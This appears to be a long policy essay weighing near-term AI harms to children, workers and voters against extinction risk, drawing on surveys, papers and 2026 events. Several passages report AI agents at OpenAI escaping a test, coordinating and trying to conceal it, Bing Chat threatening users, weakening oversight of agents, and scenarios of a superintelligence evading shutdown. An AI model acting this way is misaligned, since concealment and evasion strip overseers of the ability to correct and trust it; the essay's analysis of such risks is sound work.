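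In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of 9- to 17-year-olds who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. That is about one in nine of all the children surveyed. Only a third of these children had told a trusted adult. Children judged for themselves what counted, so their answers may include rude jokes as well as pornography, and they leave out harmful advice that the child thought was sensible. Such cases could be common, since 57% of children who use AI have asked it about their health or body, and only 35% of all those surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. There is little evidence on lasting effects, which makes this the least well understood of the four harms.

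### Age checks, parental controls and changes in design

Some laws now require companies to treat children differently, so companies must first find out which users are children. Asking for a date of birth barely affects users' privacy but stops almost nobody. Checking an identity document is more accurate but leaves someone holding sensitive records. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, collected to settle disputes about age. Software can also estimate age from a face, but when the American standards agency NIST tested such programs in 2024, even good ones were off by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell most 10-year-olds from adults, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

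OpenAI instead estimates age by analysing how people use ChatGPT. Adjusting any such method to catch more minors also makes it wrongly flag more adults. On a service with a million users, 100,000 of them minors, a check that recognises 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 10,000 children and make 45,000 adults prove their age. A service could avoid storing documents by accepting a digital token from a separate body that confirms only that the user is over 18. But even a perfect check covers only the services that use it. Common Sense Media notes that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, and children turned away from one companion app may find another with weaker checks.

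Parental controls let parents link their account to their child's, set hours of use and sometimes receive a warning if the system detects acute distress. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT a month after the Raine lawsuit. They work best for families who already talk about AI, but 44% of children in the 2026 survey said no parent had talked to them about using it safely. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that many young people seek mental health advice from chatbots without any adult knowing. An alert could save one of them, but it could also expose a gay teenager to a hostile parent or deter a child from writing about abuse at home.

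Design changes can protect children without identifying them. A company can stop rewarding replies for keeping users in the conversation, make its chatbot less like a friend, and direct users in danger to a human. The experiment with adolescents suggests that a less friendly style would reduce attachment without making the chatbot seem less helpful. Abruptly withdrawing a companion chatbot may hurt children who depend on it, so a company that closes its service to minors probably needs to do so gradually and tell them where else to find support.

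Some design changes do reduce privacy. To recognise danger that builds up across conversations, OpenAI has ChatGPT write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but they still record information about a person's mental state, and their average accuracy score was 4.34 out of 5. In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. The starting rate is not given, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Outside researchers would need access to the tests to determine the actual rates.

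The IWF wants companies to test models and build in safeguards against abuse imagery before release. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block requests and improve its filters later, but it can't stop people who have downloaded a model from removing the safeguards and continuing to use it.

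## The case for putting near-term harms first

Critics of the catastrophic-risk framing rarely set out their case step by step, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI is already doing documented harm, for example to workers, voters and children, whereas nobody has seen it cause an extinction.
2. Policy should follow evidence, because only harms that people can observe give feedback on whether a rule works.
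3. Identifiable people are suffering these harms now, and they have a claim on the state.
4. Remedies exist.

Politicians should therefore attend to these harms first.

Putting near-term harms "first" can mean different things. The weak conclusion is that governments should act on near-term harms whatever else they do, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. The strong conclusion is that they should take no action on catastrophic risk. Many critics favor a position between the two, and it is less clear that the four premises support it.

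### What the record shows

Hanna and Bender's Scientific American essay, titled online *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, cites wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. It also cites discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Ball lists fraud, AI-made child abuse imagery, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy.

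These lists only partly match the trio of jobs, elections and children, and the evidence is stronger for some of their items than for others. Police files document wrongful arrests, and a faked nude is itself proof of the harm, but the evidence on hiring and elections is much weaker. A ranking based strictly on the quality of evidence would put election disinformation well down the list and leave out forecasts of mass unemployment.

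In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, objected to SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable" ones, including misinformation and workforce displacement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) listed threats to the democratic process and disruptions in the workforce among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that other bills addressed.

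Still, the first premise doesn't depend on every harm on the list being equally well established. Some are beyond dispute, and those are enough to support the weak conclusion.

The other half of the premise, that there is no record of AI causing extinction, is true but of little use to a politician. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter against the same bill, called its harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The letter called the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real", but that was also a prediction, since the bill had not become law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answers this reasoning with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The clean record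 was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. If each launch has a 10% chance of failing, there is still a 39% chance that nine in a row will succeed (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

Extinction risk is harder to judge from past records than the risk of a shuttle launch, because nobody would survive to record an extinction. Anyone looking at the record will find that extinction hasn't happened, whether the risk is tiny or enormous, so its absence doesn't show that the risk is low. Accidents, near misses and dangerous behaviour in tests are more informative.

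A lack of precedent isn't evidence of danger either, and the critics have a better point here. Ball writes that Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, above 10%, seems to have no basis. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, distinguish probabilities based on repeated trials, such as coin flips, from those based on polling experts about something unprecedented. They think the second kind makes ignorance look like precision. Two of the speakers covered in *Why They Disagree* go further and reject any probability of AI doom as invalid.

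*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges recent versions of the argument that AI systems will tend to seek power. It holds that worldwide political concern about extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument behind it, which is probably a fair demand. But if nobody can justify putting the risk of extinction at 10%, it is hard to see how anyone can justify putting it close to zero. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, but that is also an estimate without a track record.

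### A 2025 paper and the events of 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) searched the record of 2023 to 2025 for three preconditions in the classic extinction argument: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, reports that none had appeared. It concludes that scholars should assign a low probability to catastrophe in the near term and that governments should prioritize present risks.

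The claim about strategic awareness held up for about eight months, until OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), outside investigators later found that many agents had coordinated the break-in and then tried to cover it up. Meta also disclosed a break-in by its own agents.

Ball takes a less alarming reading from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. This explains well enough how the agents got out, but not why they coordinated or tried to hide what they had done, and the engineers' inattention is also a concern. Whether the agents had "strategic awareness" depends on how strictly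 the term is defined, but they showed some of the behaviour that the paper treats as missing.

The break-ins were also cases of misalignment in the ordinary sense. Nobody died, so El Louadi could reply that lethal, uncorrectable misalignment has still not been observed. But by the time anyone observed it, it would be too late for the observation to help.

The break-ins don't bear directly on self-improvement. On that question, the paper relies mainly on two graphs, neither of which can support its case. The first shows AI performance improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power instead of plotting measured results. The formula assumes that performance improves smoothly as computing power grows, so the line would have looked smooth however the models performed. The second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice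 test of knowledge, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as the best models approached that limit. For its claim that self-improvement is irrelevant to current training, the paper also quotes a review by "McKenzie et al." that is missing from its reference list. It does acknowledge that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

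The paper's table of risks holds labour displacement and misaligned superintelligence to different standards. It classes labour displacement as "observable", with a current impact of more than 300 million jobs at risk, and misaligned superintelligence as "speculative", with an impact of "none observed". But the labour figure counts jobs that might be lost, so under a consistent standard a good part of that entry would also be classed as speculative.

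### Rules that lawmakers can test

Hanna and Bender want AI policy to be "science-driven", which makes practical sense because lawmakers often get a new rule wrong and need evidence to fix it. If a state orders chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a human being, testers can pose as teenagers a month later, and the legislature can rewrite the rule if it isn't working. Matsui (2025), a letter from a Democratic congresswoman opposing a ban on state AI laws, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that are closest to the communities already experiencing harm. Lawmakers can't test a rule against a future superintelligence in this way. Richards and colleagues argue that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people may be interesting but yields no concrete regulation, and that the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone plans.

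The argument for trial and error is probably the most persuasive part of the case, but it holds only if people can try again after a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like the Collingridge dilemma and warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

Richards and colleagues think the world can safely wait because people would see the danger coming. AI, they argue, depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build data centres and run power stations. A superintelligence that killed its suppliers would destroy itself unless machines had already taken over the whole chain of production, and nobody could automate all that in secret. They call each major step towards such an economy a "checkpoint", at which people could notice the risk and intervene,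 and they count giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction as another.

Persuasion is harder to see than mines and factories. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI system might manipulate people into doing the physical work for it, and answer that governments should fight today's scams and AI-generated falsehoods. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't provide a checkpoint. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the OpenAI break-in, expects future groups of agents to be better at hiding what they have done and thinks companies could hide such problems without fixing them. According to Futrelle, she is unsure whether another warning as clear as the break-in will come in time. People also disagree about how much time there would be between checkpoints. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view that advanced AI will spread slowly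 and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

Governments can, however, act on evidence that falls short of proof. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence alongside observed harms. Nuclear regulators use similar methods because they can't let reactors melt down to learn about the risks. If these methods count, the principle that policy should follow evidence doesn't automatically favour near-term harms.

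Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence is skewed. Researchers find more of it for harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies decide how much to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical about superintelligence, take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top goal and to build resilience against catastrophes, but they oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence.

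The demand for proof can also be used against the people who make it. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met in 1953 and decided to respond to research on smoking by calling for more research. In a 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. A politician who insists that the state may act only on proven harm can expect chatbot companies to make the same argument when bereaved families sue them.

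### Harris's question

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave the best-known statement of the moral premise in London on 1 November 2023, just before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) observed that people called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "existential" because these could endanger humanity's existence. She then described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and democracy, if people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

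Harris's question changes the meaning of "existential" from the end of humanity to the ruin of one life. It is a good reply to anyone who ranks harms only by the number of victims, but it would be a poor argument that the two are equally bad, since extinction would kill the pensioner along with everyone else. Harris didn't claim that they were equal. She said the threats to humanity were profound and demanded global action, and that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

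Loi and colleagues offer a theory to support her intuition, arguing that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people, because the result would outweigh any wrong done to people alive today. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation gives the same answer however unlikely the outcome is.

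Both objections work well against arguments that rely on infinite stakes and minute probabilities. They do little against Hubinger, who puts the probability above 10% and counts everyone now alive among the potential victims. Those people have a right to life too, so a critic who finds 10% absurd has to dispute that figure rather than appeal to rights.

People whom AI has already hurt have a real claim, but it is mainly a claim to redress. The parents of a child who died after months of using a chatbot can ask for an investigation and, if the company was at fault, for compensation. A court can provide much of this, and a government can still guard against other risks. A new safety rule comes too late for their child. It protects future children, who can't be identified yet any more than the victims of a future catastrophe can. The catastrophe may be much less certain, but that is a question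 of evidence.

A claim to redress would therefore rule out prevention only if a government couldn't do both. Richards and colleagues argue that laws, money and attention are limited. This is the distraction argument, and it needs separate evidence.

### Whether remedies exist

Richards and colleagues point to proposed solutions for present harms, such as the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and recommendations from the World Economic Forum. These are calls to action and don't show whether a measure works. Among the remedies that have been tested, wage insurance and AI tutors that give hints have done fairly well, but retraining has a mediocre record.

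El Louadi rates the tractability of labour displacement as "high" and that of misaligned superintelligence as "near-zero". The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held nearly the opposite view. They estimated the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at about 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Such efforts lowered the estimate for misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was still 11% after the same kind of efforts, one of only five among the 24 risks that stayed above 10%.

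These numbers warrant caution because risks that start high have more room to fall. The study's definition of catastrophe also includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so unemployment could qualify even if nobody died. But the experts evidently thought that some future harms have remedies too. Even Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree on one precaution against extinction, keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

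### How far the critics go

Harris holds the weak conclusion, as do Loi and colleagues, who say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and wants "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". They reject making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, the sole focus of policy. AlgorithmWatch has since hardened its tone. Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, wrote in April 2026 that "AI risks" had meant "actual, proven risks" to policymakers until a few years earlier, and that the talk of extinction draws more on films than on facts.

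Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible and that some research on it should continue, but they don't think it deserves to be a global priority like pandemics or nuclear war. This could be right, but it depends on their checkpoints and their low estimate of the risk, and the documented harms don't establish either.

Ball is closer to the strong conclusion. He thinks the dangers of AI require urgent legislation, "but not because of apocalyptic fantasies". In a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed rather than the probabilities, and he describes the extinction story as one the industry has imposed on everyone else. That may explain why so many people believe the story, but it doesn't show that the story is false. If the chance of extinction really were 10%, it wouldn't matter who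 had started talking about it.

Hanna and Bender hold the strong conclusion outright. They call the extinction scenarios imaginary, and in a KQED interview about their later book, *The AI Con*, they described AI's boosters and doomers as two sides of the same coin. Unlike Ball, they give a reason to think the probability is close to zero. The strong conclusion needs such a reason, and the four premises don't provide one. They wrote in early 2024 that language models produce fluent text without understanding it and cannot reason. That claim has become harder to defend since AI agents organised a break-in and tried to hide it.

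## The case for putting catastrophe first

People who want politicians to deal with catastrophe first seldom deny that AI already hurts people, but they argue that the chance of a catastrophe is too high to ignore and that the loss would be vast and permanent. They add that there may be no second attempt after a first failure to control a very powerful AI system. They also think courts, markets and existing agencies already do something about smaller harms but can't do the same about a catastrophe.

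The claim that there would be no second attempt holds for extinction and for a permanent loss of control, but not for most catastrophes. If terrorists used AI to make a disease that killed 100,000 people, governments would learn a great deal from it. The argument is therefore strongest for extinction and permanent loss of control, the outcomes for which there is the least evidence.

A company that expects a lawsuit over a teenager's death has a reason to fix its chatbot, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller catastrophe, victims could recover no more than the company was worth, so the company has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost ten times its value or a thousand times. Customers don't exert much pressure either, because a system can serve them well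 until it causes a disaster.

Still, the existing system doesn't correct smaller harms very well. Megan Garcia's lawsuit took 15 months to settle, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. A graduate who can't find a job has no one to sue. The most we can say is probably that the state has some ways to deal with these harms and far fewer to deal with the risk of extinction.

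### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He gives the example of emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Price thinks the same asymmetry puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk of extinction. They would need to be extremely confident, and he doubts that they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

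Price's main example of what happens otherwise is the Challenger disaster, which Casper and colleagues also use. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer, even though they had no large statistical trials. Seven people died on Challenger, whereas an extinction would kill eight billion. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

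The comparison has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. The engineers who warned about Challenger had designed the part that failed, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and leading AI scientists disagree about the danger. NASA also had people whose job was to assess such warnings, though they failed at it. Price wrote that no institution yet did this for AI, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, now does part of the job.

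The emergency-room example also works partly because little is lost if the alarm is false. Some precautions against an AI catastrophe are similarly cheap, such as paying researchers to study how to control advanced systems, and even a small risk of extinction justifies them. A long halt to AI development could do great harm, since it would delay useful medicines along with dangerous systems. To justify a halt, a government would need better evidence that the danger is real and that halting would reduce it.

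Price's paper recommends that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks, and it treats the split between the two camps as an unnecessary distraction. It makes a good argument for examining the risk of extinction closely, but it doesn't ask politicians to put that risk ahead of everything else or show that they should.

### Eight million lives or 8,000

People who rank extinction above other problems usually argue from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In a world of 8 billion people, a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the reduction were only one in a million, the policy would save 8,000.

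A $10 billion policy would cost $1,250 per life in the first case and $1.25 million in the second. American regulators generally accept costs of around $10 million to prevent one death, so the policy is worthwhile in both cases, and remains so until the reduction in risk falls below about one in 8 million.

But a worthwhile policy doesn't necessarily deserve priority. Charity evaluators estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries save a life for around $5,000. If those programmes could absorb another $10 billion at that rate, they would save 2 million people. The AI policy does four times better if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but 250 times worse if it lowers the risk by one in a million.

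Nobody can measure which figure is right, because history runs only once and no record could distinguish a 5% chance of extinction from a 4.9% chance. Knowing the size of the risk wouldn't be enough to judge a particular bill either. Someone who accepts that the risk is 10% may still think the bill would do nothing about it, or would make it worse by handing the lead to a less careful developer. If the bill made it worse, the expected number of lives saved would be negative. The 272 experts' estimates of how much precautions would help don't settle this, because they cover far more than extinction.

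The example counts only people alive today. If it also counted trillions of possible future people, a policy could look worthwhile even if its chance of preventing extinction were one in a trillion. Philosophers call this relative of Pascal's wager "Pascal's mugging", after a story about an unarmed mugger who promises the victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look rational. A government that reasoned this way would have to obey whoever told the most extreme story. It could also hardly approve anything, and Price concedes that NASA could reasonably have asked whether it was ever supposed to launch.

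Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer about the size of the risk, but the amount by which a policy would reduce that risk could still be tiny. A legislator told that a 10% risk makes a bill necessary should still ask how much of that 10% the bill would remove, and how.

### Where the estimates come from

The most cited estimates come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, along with those of a 2022 survey of 738 researchers. Asked to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad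 outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% a year earlier.

Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about extinction. The table compares their answers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament and with the figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026. The tournament included 88 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

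| Who | Outcome | By when? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (661 answers) | The same, because people cannot control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (655 answers) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |
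| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be twice as likely as extinction from AI by any route, because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and people like round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. But the wording evidently matters a lot. Even stranger, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

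Worried researchers may also have been keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which gives the 2023 response rate as 15%, argues that this had little effect. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. It also suggests that 5% may be what people write when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

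The medians also hide wide disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the first question in the table ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, which mostly gave answers close to 10%. These answers don't independently support Hubinger, because the models were probably reproducing published polls and other human writing. The median also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when organisers asked nearly the same question before a public event at Harvard, but people who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most.

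Few AI researchers appear to consider existential risk their greatest worry about AI. A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most, without offering a list of answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at only 4%.

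The two surveys are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents said that AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want is a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many researchers seem to accept the first premise of the catastrophe case without accepting its conclusion, though 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

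The sceptical estimates are not tiny either. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, or 30 million expected deaths, and is far above Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If LeCun is right, no policy can lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, because the total risk is smaller than that.

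These personal estimates often refer to different outcomes. Yoshua Bengio's 20% was the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei's 10–25% was the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", so neither is a probability of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race, quotes both as evidence of a consensus.

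Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he posted the figure on X in support of Jacob Coxon. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), he considered the current risk low and was warning about future AI without proper safeguards. His estimate implies an expected 80 million deaths a year over the decade, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. If Hubinger is right, extinction deserves to come first even for a politician who cares only about people alive today.

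However, the 10% figure is one person's judgment. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of alignment science says "10%", the public assumes it's an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. That's a good reason not to trust the exact number, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

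### What 2026 added

Both sides find support in the events of 2026. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read part of a letter from the AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It wrote that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement.

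The letter provides some evidence about self-improvement, which the summer's break-ins did not. AI that helps human researchers work faster is still a long way from AI that improves itself alone, but faster research leaves less time to solve safety problems before the next model arrives.

The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two days later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on the institute's tests, that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

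This is probably the best new evidence for the catastrophe case. It suggests that people would be less likely to catch a misaligned system, but it doesn't show how likely such a system is to try to harm anyone. A sceptic can also point out that the institute found the problem through testing and warned the prime minister before a disaster, as a safety body should. Burnham responded in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) by urging other countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the institute, nobody yet has a reliable way to guarantee that control.

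Burnham also told the committee that the attackers who hit the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week seemed to have had help from AI, according to The Straits Times. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. People worried about catastrophe see dangerous skills spreading to anyone who wants them, while those focused on near-term harms see criminals doing damage now that ordinary security could prevent. The centre thought good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks make large-scale misuse more plausible, but they provide very little evidence about extinction.

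### Are people the real danger?

Lazar and colleagues' view that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology has become a common objection to the catastrophe case. Swoboda and colleagues call it the argument from human frailty. In their account, the argument is that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. Governments can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

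Part of this is right. Stricter working practices at OpenAI would have helped to prevent the summer's break-in, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings are always necessary, though. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but by that standard so is every technological accident, if one traces the decisions back far enough, and the claim no longer helps a government decide what to do. Advisers have to work out which failings matter most, and this may require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, nobody can write a rule to stop AI agents from secretly coordinating without first studying how they might do it.

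They also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This seems a stronger point than the rather abstract example of the separate research groups.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related objection by defining risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. If AI helps someone design a "supervirus", the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. Benthall therefore thinks people who fear extinction should treat public health and liability for making such viruses as urgent, whether or not anyone uses AI. AI would only bring forward an invention people could have made later without it.

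That is good advice about misuse, because a laboratory that checks orders for dangerous genes protects people whoever designed the sequence. But a few years' delay could be very valuable if it gave governments time to prepare vaccines. The advice works less well against misalignment, because a system that will use any means to reach its goal can choose one that nobody has guarded. Benthall treats domination by AI as a separate question and wants social scientists and complex-systems researchers to study it.

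### Could people stop in time?

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on, such as automating the economy and giving AI control of weapons. They add two more, since people could also decline to build a superintelligence or shut it down once it became threatening. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the first of these as "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI system trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

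Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint after someone builds a superintelligence. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places. If it were running power grids and banks, switching it off could cause enormous damage.

This reply is persuasive largely because it defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain, which would include evading control. The first dangerous systems may have less even abilities, with excellent programming skills but mediocre judgment, and people might well catch them. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test tried to hide what they had done, but investigators found out.

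Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the remaining checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence. But developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, and all of them would have to agree to stop. New models have often had abilities that their makers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Weaker oversight makes the danger harder to recognise, and if people lost control gradually, there might be no obvious moment to stop.

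Agreement may be closer than it was in 2023, now that more than 1,100 AI company employees have asked for tools to pace development. But the advice "don't build one" is hard to follow without government action. Someone has to decide which systems are too dangerous to build and check that no company or country is building them, probably before anyone can prove the danger.

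## Does talk of extinction distract from near-term harms?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios in November 2026 that the focus on existential risk "is stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he also has many worries about things that are already going to happen, and he expects a panic about AI killing everyone to make it impossible to discuss them. He would like a policy that encourages companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he is surprised by how rarely the debate includes the views of workers and managers.

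Marcus went further in September, writing that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse, and El Louadi warns that speculative risks "divert attention to science fiction". These claims about cause and effect need evidence of their own, because how likely AI is to kill everyone doesn't determine whether talking about it has these effects.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument like this:

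1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps tech executives dominate the policy debate while they push for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

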